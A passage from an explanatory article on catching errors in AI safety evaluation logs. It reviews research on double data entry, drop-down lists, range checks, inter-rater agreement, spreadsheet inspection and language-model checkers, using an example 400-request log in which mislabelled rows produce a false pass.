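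The paper reports an error rate of 0% at every site after correction, meaning that no differences between the two entries remained. Both entries could still contain the same error. If a nurse wrote the wrong temperature on a form, both clerks would have typed it. If a handwritten 1 looked like a 7, both may have typed 7.

The cut-off answer in F138 is this kind of source error. Both typists would accurately copy the grader's "safe", and a second grader who read only the cell, not the transcript, would probably agree with it.

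### Is double entry worth its price?

Some researchers think double entry isn't worth the effort, partly because typing errors can be very rare. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, compared methods on questionnaires from 200 hip-replacement patients. Single entry produced eight errors in 4,776 tick-box questions, or 0.17%, and double entry produced one. At those rates, typing 400 labels a second time would prevent 0.6 errors on average. The true error rates may be slightly higher, because the researchers treated a value as correct whenever single entry, double entry and a scanner all agreed on it.

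Another reason is that the errors seldom matter. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* examined four trials of a drug against intestinal worms. Double entry reduced wrong entries but had little effect on the estimated infection rates or on how the trials classified the drug's efficacy. Pronker, Geerts and colleagues (2011) complain more broadly that no study had shown the rules on managing trial data to be effective, in *Improving the quality of drug research or simply increasing its cost*.

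King and Lashley (2000), in *A quantifiable alternative to double data entry*, propose checking only a sample of records using a continuous sampling plan, a method from factory quality control. In the standard version, the checker inspects every record until a set number in a row are correct, then inspects only a fraction, and returns to inspecting every record after finding an error. The team can calculate the cost and the expected quality in advance.

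These objections matter less for a small log. A drug trial may collect hundreds of thousands of values, so typing them twice takes a lot of work, and one wrong value rarely changes an average much. In the example log, a single label can move the count from four to five and reverse the verdict, and typing all 400 labels again takes 20 minutes at three seconds each. Sampling works best when records are collected for long enough that the error rate settles, but an ad hoc evaluation may last only three days. In the vaccine trial in the Philippines described in *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial*, settling took six to seven months, and some types of form still had high error rates.

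### Drop-down lists, required fields and range checks

A drop-down list limits a cell to a few permitted entries. It would have prevented three of the four mismatches ("FAIL", "harmful" and the label with an extra space) in the false pass where eight harmful answers were counted as four. But someone can still choose "safe" when they mean "harmful".

The fourth mismatch was an empty cell, which a required field can prevent. An online form can block a record from being saved until someone chooses a label. An ordinary spreadsheet can't do this, and Excel applies its drop-down rules only to typed entries, so pasting in a block of labels can bypass or delete the rules. A required field also needs an accurate option for every case, including "no answer" for failed calls and "unsure" for doubtful cases.

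There is little measured evidence that lists reduce errors. *Comparison of Electronic Data Capture (EDC) with the Standard Data Capture Method* found error rates of 1.1% to 6.3% in fields where staff picked one option, compared with 3.3% to 16.7% in date fields. But the fields recorded different information, and dates may be harder to get right. The evidence lacks an experiment in which people enter the same labels both by typing and by choosing from a list. The case for a drop-down list in a safety log therefore rests mainly on logic, since a list makes certain errors impossible and takes a minute to set up.

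A range check flags values outside set limits, such as a test date in the wrong year. Mauri, Karampoiki and colleagues (2008), in *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact*, compared such checks with rereading randomly chosen records from a Greek survey of 6,446 people. Staff checked each flagged or randomly chosen entry against the paper form. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, show roughly how many wrong entries the whole survey contained, judging by the random sample, and how many of them the range check found.

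| Field | Flagged entries that were wrong | Random entries that were wrong | Wrong entries in the whole survey | Found by the range check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 11 of 416 (2.6%) | 1 of 800 (0.1%) | about 8 | 11 |
| Number of children | 12 of 223 (5.4%) | 9 of 800 (1.1%) | about 73 | 12 |
| Age at marriage | 5 of 336 (1.5%) | 15 of 424 (3.5%) | about 122 | 5 |

Mauri and colleagues conclude that electronic checks are more effective, and for the first two fields a flagged entry was indeed far more likely to be wrong than a random one. They also describe a positive trend for age at marriage, but their counts show the opposite. The estimate for age is very rough because it rests on a single error. For the other two fields, the range check seems to have missed most of the errors, presumably because a wrong age at marriage is usually still believable.

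The paper's title describes double entry as an avoidable cost, but the study tested feedback instead. Auditors secretly checked the work of the survey's only data manager, and a colleague then went through the mistakes with the data manager before the next batch. The error rate did not fall over four batches, which is evidence against relying on feedback to make one typist more careful. For double entry, the paper cites a 1992 trial that found no significant reduction in errors.

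Range checks work best on the details that testers record alongside the answers. They can flag an out-of-range request number such as 1377, a date outside the three days of testing or a model version that doesn't exist. They are nearly useless for labels, because a wrong "safe" is still a valid entry. The two sites in Mali had validation rules in their database and still had the highest error rates in the study.

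### A written guide and a second reader

None of these checks helps when graders disagree about what "harmful" means. A short labelling guide can help by settling the common doubtful cases before labelling starts. For the example test, the rule might be that an answer is harmful if it gives usable steps, even after a refusal, and safe if it explains in general terms how a crime works. The guide should also give the exact word for each label, and the label for an empty answer. Two people can try it on 20 or 30 answers, discuss the ones they labelled differently and rewrite the unclear parts. If the guide changes later, someone has to recheck the rows already labelled.

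Paulsen and colleagues prepared detailed decision rules for unclear questionnaire answers, but they did not compare results with and without the rules. How much a written guide reduces wrong safety labels is therefore an open question. The argument for writing one is that graders can't apply a definition consistently unless they share it.

In blind second labelling, a second person labels the same answers without seeing the first person's labels. This catches slips, as double entry does, and also reveals differences of judgement. It takes much longer than retyping because the second person has to read every answer. At 30 seconds each, 400 answers take more than three hours.

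The closest controlled evidence comes from people who extract figures from published medical trials. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues had 100 participants record numbers of side effects and then cross-check the results. Counted per trial, the error rate fell from 65% to 45% for drug trials and from 60% to 40% for trials of other treatments, so cross-checking removed about a third of the errors. Finding numbers in a journal article is harder than choosing between two labels, but the result is a reason not to assume that two readers will catch every error.

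Labels may contain fewer errors if the second person works without seeing the first person's labels. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* (Saldanha, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier study in which having a second person correct the first person's work led to about 20% more errors than independent extraction, though independent extraction took about 50% longer. That study had only four participants and one topic, so it is weak evidence. A team also needs independent labels to measure how often its graders disagree.

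### When 98% agreement is not enough

Suppose two colleagues, A and B, label all 400 answers independently. They agree that four are harmful and 388 are safe, and they disagree on the other eight.

| | B: harmful | B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A: safe | 4 | 388 | 392 |
| Total | 8 | 392 | 400 |

They agree on 392 of 400 answers, or 98%, which sounds excellent. But each of them chose "safe" 98% of the time, so they would have agreed on nearly all the answers even if they had handed out their labels at random. Cohen's kappa is a measure that allows for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

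```
observed agreement:  (4 + 388) / 400                   = 0.98
chance agreement:    (8/400)² + (392/400)²             = 0.9608
kappa:               (0.98 - 0.9608) / (1 - 0.9608)    = 0.49
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here the colleagues achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance. If half of the answers had been harmful and the colleagues had differed on the same number, eight, with four in each direction, kappa would have been 0.96. In the actual labels, they agreed on four of the 12 answers that at least one of them called harmful.

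The pass rule allows four harmful answers, so the verdict depends entirely on the eight disputed rows.

| How the team treats the disputed answers | Harmful answers | Rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only if both said so | 4 | 1% | pass |
| Use A's labels alone, or B's alone | 8 | 2% | fail |
| Harmful if either said so | 12 | 3% | fail |

The model fails under either colleague's labels, but it passes if an answer counts as harmful only when both label it harmful. If a third person decides the eight disputed cases, the model passes only if that person rules all of them safe. The team should therefore choose how to resolve disagreements before it sees the labels, and the third person should not know how many harmful answers would change the verdict.

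Even 12 may be too low. B found four of the eight answers that A found. If all 12 answers are really harmful and the colleagues miss harmful answers independently, this suggests that B catches about half of all harmful answers. Since B found eight in total, there would be about 16, and both colleagues would have missed about four. If both tend to miss the same kinds of answer, they would have missed more.

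In their human reviews of the airline benchmark, Kirgis and colleagues and the Amazon team disagreed about whether nine of the 50 tasks were flawed. Their agreement was only 82%, but kappa was 0.64, higher than in the example, because about half of the tasks were flawed and chance agreement was only 50%. Graders judging harmful answers might agree more or less often, and a team can find out for its own test only by having two people label the same answers.

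Kappa measures agreement, not accuracy. Garza and colleagues make this distinction for clinical data, where many studies report how often two records match without determining which is right. Two graders who share a misunderstanding, or who both read a cut-off answer, can reach a kappa of 1 and both be wrong. For a test that allows at most four harmful answers, a list of the rows on which the graders disagreed is more useful than kappa.

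### Removing the copying

A tester can avoid most entry errors by having a script send the requests and write the log. In outline, it needs only a few lines:

```
for number, request in enumerate(requests, start=1):
    reply = ask_model(model, temperature, request)
    save_row(number, today, model, temperature, request, reply)
```

The script, like an evaluation harness, saves each request with its settings and the full answer. People then add only the label and any notes, ideally in a simple form that shows one answer at a time, so they don't have to find the matching row.

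Medical researchers have measured the benefit of automatic transfer. In *Evaluating the impact of electronic health record*, staff who copied patient data into a trial database by hand got 3.3% of values wrong (100 of 3,023), while software that transferred the data directly got 0.02% wrong (1 of 4,768). In *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart*, a program extracted the numbers from 100 lung-function reports and gave identical results when run again. People entering the data by hand, with double entry, made six errors in 1,100 values. Five were typing errors, and the sixth recorded a male patient as female, which is a valid entry but the wrong one, like "safe" entered in place of "harmful" in an evaluation log.

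Both comparisons involve structured records, where each number has a known place. A chatbot's answer is free text, but the script only has to save it, which is easier than extracting a number from it. The evidence therefore supports automating columns A to F. It doesn't extend to the label in column G, because the software in these studies transferred values that someone had already recorded, without interpreting them.

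## Which checks on formulas and summaries reduce errors?

A log with 400 correct labels can still lead to the wrong conclusion if the summary formula counts the wrong word or someone miscopies the percentage into the report. Most research on catching such mistakes is about inspection, in which a person systematically reads every cell or formula. The participants were mainly students checking business spreadsheets, and none of the experiments used an AI evaluation log.

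Inspecting a spreadsheet takes more than a quick look. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, report that 16% of the financial professionals in one poll said their firms tested nearly all important spreadsheets, but most of them used "testing" to mean looking the spreadsheet over.

### How many errors do inspectors find?

Researchers usually test manual inspection by planting errors in a spreadsheet and asking people to find them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) cites eight such experiments, in which 982 participants found 63% of the errors.

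Groups find more errors than individuals because they combine what each member finds alone. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had 60 students look for eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. No group found an error that all its members had missed alone, and one group left out an error that a member had already found. Three colleagues could therefore inspect a log separately and combine their lists without meeting.

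If each person had an independent 63% chance of finding any error, three people together would find 95% of the errors (1 − 0.37³). The groups found fewer mainly because some errors are hard for everyone to find, so a fourth or fifth reader would probably add little.

In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) asked 13 professionals and 34 accounting and finance students to correct 42 planted errors.

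| Type of error | Number planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Breach of a company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Clerical, such as spelling | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% |

Most of the professionals thought the clerical errors were irrelevant, which was reasonable for their spreadsheet. But a misspelled label in an evaluation log can change the conclusion.

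One of the faulty formulas closely resembles the pass rule in J3:

```
=IF(F10+F18>7000,"Exceeds Limit","Within Limit")
```

The limit should have been 70,000, according to the instructions on the sheet. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. That 38% is five of 13 people, a sample too small to tell much about the effect of experience. But the result does show that people can read a short, simple formula and approve it with the wrong limit. Someone who inspects J3 should have the written pass rule open beside it.

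Corrections can also be wrong. For another formula, 46% of the professionals noticed a problem but wrote a replacement that was still incorrect. Most of them had fixed only one of the two errors in the original formula.

### Why omissions are hard to see

Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, gives rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% for errors in formulas, and about zero for errors in the overall design, including omissions. Not all the evidence fits these ranges. In an experiment by Warren Anderson, described in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, only 32% of 65 people noticed a typing error in the data, while 58% noticed that a formula left out a variable.

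Missing rows are harder to detect than a missing variable in a formula, which a reader can look for by comparing the formula with its heading. If some requests were never logged, every row and formula in the log can still be correct, so an inspector would have to compare the log with something outside it, such as the original list of requests. Panko therefore advises inspectors to learn what a spreadsheet is supposed to do before they read it.

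Anderson also planted two errors involving COUNTIF, the function in J1. About half of the participants found one, but only 8% found the other. Nearly half (48%) missed a range that was too short, like one in J1 that stops at row 301.

### Natural errors and auditing software

Planted errors may not resemble the ones people make by accident. Researchers tend to plant errors that are easy to define, whereas many natural errors begin with a misunderstanding of the problem. Aurigemma and Panko therefore used 44 spreadsheets that students had built for an earlier experiment. The spreadsheets contained 97 natural errors, and they classified 84% of these as planning errors, in which the builder had the wrong idea before typing anything.

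Other students, who each inspected one of these spreadsheets, found 56% of the errors, not far below the usual rate for planted errors. They found 69% of the errors in carrying out a correct plan but only 48% of the planning errors.

Auditing software, which searches a spreadsheet for suspicious cells such as a formula that refers to a blank, did far worse. Five students, who knew where the errors were, ran Excel's error checker and a program called Spreadsheet Professional, then judged whether each program had usefully flagged each error. Only five of their 970 judgements were positive, and all five came from the same student.

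Programs of this kind had done much better on planted errors. In a 2001 test by Nixon and O'Hara, the two best found 84% and 80% of 17 errors. But Nixon, who had planted the errors, also ran most of the programs and decided whether they had succeeded.

In the audit of 50 working spreadsheets by Powell and colleagues, auditors found most of the known errors with the help of software. They ran two programs, Spreadsheet Professional and XL Analyst, and then studied a map that marked each cell as a label, a number or a formula and showed which formulas were copies. Next they checked the cells that Spreadsheet Professional had flagged, and finally they read the remaining formulas. The map led them to 44% of the errors, the flags to 35%, reading to 18% and XL Analyst to 3%.

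This order favoured the software, because the readers could find only the errors it had missed. About 90% of the software's flags were false alarms, which wasted a lot of time, and it missed 64% of the cells that the auditors eventually judged wrong.

A map shows breaks in a pattern, such as a typed number in a column of copied formulas. The example log has only three formulas, so reading them is quicker. A map would be more useful if every row had a formula that turned the label into a 1 or a 0. A general auditing program could not detect that this team uses "FAIL" and "unsafe" to mean the same thing.

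### Advice with little support

In *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research*, Panko argues that researchers should test recommended practices before anyone relies on them. Named ranges are an example of why this testing is needed. A named range is a word that stands for a block of cells, so J1 could contain `=COUNTIF(labels,"unsafe")` instead of referring to G2:G401. Textbooks and companies recommend named ranges because they make formulas easier to read.

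*An Exploratory Analysis of the Impact of Named Ranges* (McKeever, McDaid and Bishop, 2009) found that novices corrected significantly fewer errors in a spreadsheet with named ranges than another group did in the same spreadsheet without them. The study had only 21 participants, but a controlled experiment, *How do Range Names Hinder Novice Spreadsheet Debugging Performance?* (2010), also found that names hindered novices, even when the name did not cause the error. *Effect of Range Naming Conventions on Reliability and Development Time* (2011) found that names did not make novices faster or more accurate at building formulas either.

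Experts may benefit more from named ranges. But a name hides the row numbers, which is a particular disadvantage in a log. A reader can see that G2:G301 stops too early, but has to look up where "labels" stops.

Many guides also recommend putting all the inputs in a separate area. Panko doubts this advice too, because participants in his unpublished pilot study made many more errors when a formula had to refer to cells off the screen. He finds more support for keeping formulas short, since people detect fewer errors in long ones.

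Psychology articles whose authors had shared the statistical work had no fewer errors than other articles in a study by Veldkamp, Nuijten and colleagues (2014), *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science*. The researchers surveyed authors about who had analysed the data, reported the results and checked them in 697 articles, then ran statcheck, which recalculates p-values, on the articles. Of the articles statcheck could read, 63% had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 20% had one that may have changed whether a result counted as significant.

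This is weaker evidence against sharing the work than it seems. The researchers could match survey answers with p-values for only 210 articles, and teams may share the work more often when the analysis is difficult. An article also counted as shared if two people had taken part in a task, even if neither had repeated the other's work. The survey gives reason to doubt that involving a second person in the analysis reduces errors, but it did not test independent recalculation.

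### Making a summary that readers can check

Statcheck works because psychologists report numbers that have to agree with each other. It reads only results in a standard format, so it could extract results from only 430 of the 697 articles. A journal could run it before publication and ask authors to fix the mismatches, but Veldkamp and colleagues looked only at published articles, so their results don't show how many errors this would prevent.

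A safety report can let readers check its rates by giving the count and the number of requests with each one, as in "8 of 400 (2%)". Readers who have only the percentage and the number of requests can still catch some errors. With 400 requests, the rate must be a multiple of 0.25%, so a reported rate of 1.1% is either wrong or based on a different denominator.

Recalculating the ratios would also have exposed the outdated caption in the Claude Opus 4 system card. But it would not catch a miscount, because "4 of 400 (1%)" is internally consistent even when the real count is eight. To find that error, someone has to check the count against the log.

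### Four cheap tests on the example log

In the false pass described earlier, J1 missed four of the eight harmful answers. Three had labels that did not exactly match "unsafe" (one had an extra space, and the others were "FAIL" and "harmful"), and the fourth had no label. The 392 answers other than those eight were labeled "safe". The table shows the results several quick tests would have given.

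| Test | Result | Exposes the false pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Count the filled label cells, which should equal 400 | 399 | Yes, through the blank cell |
| Add the "safe" and "unsafe" labels, which should equal 400 | 396 | Yes, through all four cells |
| List every distinct label with its count | Four unexpected entries | Yes |
| Change the last "safe" to "unsafe" in a copy of the log | J1 rises from 4 to 5, as it should | No |
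| Recalculate with the same COUNTIF formula | 4 | No |
| Recalculate by subtracting the "safe" labels from 400 | 8 | Yes |

**Totals.** Finding the blank cell is enough to change the verdict, provided that someone then reads the transcript. But a count of filled cells would include a cell that held only a space, so adding up the two permitted labels is safer:

```
=COUNTIF(G2:G401,"safe")+COUNTIF(G2:G401,"unsafe")      gives 396
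```

The number 400 must come from a source outside the log, such as the list of requests. If someone counts the rows in the log instead, both numbers in the comparison will omit any lost rows.

This test is also useful for published research. Powell and colleagues included a table of how they found their 483 errors. The individual entries add up correctly, but the printed totals for three of the four methods are wrong, and the four totals add up to 481. Summing across the bottom row would have revealed the difference, though it is too small to matter.

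A pivot table lists each distinct label in the column and counts its rows. It takes a minute or two to make and shows which labels are wrong and how many rows are affected. If some rows contain "unsafe" with an extra space, the label will seem to be listed twice, which is a clue to the error.

Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, recommends testing each small part of a program before combining the parts. A tester can check the log's formulas against known answers by filling the label column in a copy with four "unsafe" labels and 396 "safe" ones and confirming that J3 shows a pass. The tester can then change the last row from "safe" to "unsafe" and confirm that J3 shows a fail. Using the last row also reveals a range that stops too early. J2 will not change if someone has pasted a fixed percentage over its formula.

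These test rows use the correct labels, so they can't reveal that the graders used different ones. A team could instead mix a few answers it already knows to be harmful into the set each grader receives. The count of those known answers would then be too low because one grader writes "FAIL". The stray space and the blank cell might still go undetected, because they were accidents and may not happen again on the added answers.

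Powell and colleagues found few errors by trying out different inputs, partly because they often couldn't tell which cells were inputs and which were results. In a small log, the tester can tell them apart and can work out the right answer by counting.

A second person should recalculate summary figures from the labels, or preferably the transcripts, using a different method, because copying the formula would also copy any mistake in it. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) describes similar professional guidance in radiotherapy, where every calculation of how long to run a treatment beam should have a second calculation that uses an independent method and independent data.

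Separate calculations can agree on a wrong answer. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave 20 language models the wall-building problem from Panko's experiments. Sixteen calculated the correct bid of £1,934.40 for a granite wall. Two of the other four, Mistral and an old version of GPT-4, gave £2,683.20. Someone who used one to check the other would have found no discrepancy.

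None of the four tests would detect a harmful answer labelled "safe", or a column of labels that someone sorted separately from the answers. I know of no experiment that measures how many errors these tests prevent, so the argument for using them is based on the arithmetic and on how little time they take.

### Language models as checkers

Language models can now reliably find errors in short calculations. In October 2026, Nusrat tested 12 models on medical physics calculations, half of which contained a planted error. Other studies gave models whole research papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested a checker on published AI papers.

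| Study | What the models checked | Planted errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nusrat, five best models | Calculations with the working shown | 99–100% | 0–1% of correct calculations |
| Nusrat, other seven models | The same | 69–99% | 2–67% of correct calculations |
| Litvak | Whole psychology papers | 30–71% per system, 93% combined | Not measured |
| *To Err Is Human* | Whole AI papers | 60% | 17% of reported mistakes |

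The three formulas in a log are more like a short calculation than a research paper. For an untested log, the chance of at least one formula error was 3.0% to 8.7%. If a model caught 99% of such errors and raised false alarms on 1% of correct logs, 75% to 90% of its alarms would be real. With Mistral Large 3's rates of 96% and 67%, only 4% to 12% of alarms would be real. These figures assume that results from medical physics carry over to safety logs. Also, most of the errors Nusrat planted were large.

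Teams should show the model the working as well as the result. When Nusrat showed only the final result, false alarms from one of the weaker models, gpt-oss-20b, rose from 5% to 39%. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 6 of 20 wrong results that left out a correction, even though it applied that correction every time it did the calculation itself. A team could therefore ask a model to do the calculation and use a formula to compare the two numbers, instead of asking whether the existing number looks right.

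Models also have trouble noticing omissions. The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all made by deleting information from a paper. Nusrat's best models did catch the missing correction in every worksheet, because the rules of the field require it. A model checking a log has no such rules unless the team supplies them, so the team should give it the number of requests sent, the permitted labels and the pass rule.

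Large workbooks are still difficult for language models. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), the best of eight models from early 2026 repaired about half of the faulty cells in business workbooks that averaged 21 sheets, and got only 12% of the workbooks completely right. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested newer models on questions about professional workbooks, and the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, gave a fully correct answer in 38.3% of attempts. Professionals had based these questions on work where models had already failed them, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably higher. One failed answer left out three tenancies, including one that a filter had hidden.

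Models can also catch contradictions in a summary, as one did with the mislabelled Mythos Preview charts. An expert quoted in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* credited an AI reviewer with noticing that a paper's numbers were in the wrong order, which produced an impossible heart rate. A release report with "1% harmful" written above a table showing 2% has the same kind of mistake.

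### Time, coverage and evidence

The times below are rough estimates for the example log, not measurements.

| Check | Time needed | Errors caught | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads every formula | 5 minutes | A little over half of natural errors, few omissions | Good, from many experiments on business spreadsheets |
| Three people read separately and combine their lists | 15 minutes in total | About 80% of planted errors | Moderate, mostly from students |
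| Auditing software | 10 minutes or more | Breaks in a pattern of copied formulas | Conflicting |
| Named ranges | 5 minutes | None shown | Experiments found that they hinder novices |
| Sharing the analysis without repeating it | Varies | None shown | One survey, which can't establish cause |
| Total of permitted labels against requests sent | 2 minutes | Lost rows, blanks and unexpected labels | Logic only |
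| Count of every distinct label | 2 minutes | Unexpected labels and blanks | Logic only |
| Rows with known answers | 10 minutes | Short ranges, overwritten formulas and wrong limits | Logic only |
| Recalculation by a different method | 15 minutes | Most formula errors, but not wrong labels | Mainly logic |
| Count and denominator beside every rate | 1 minute | Numbers that contradict each other | Statcheck finds such errors, but prevention is a separate question |
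| Strong language model, given the formulas and the rules | 5 minutes | Most errors in short calculations | Good in medical physics, untested on safety logs |
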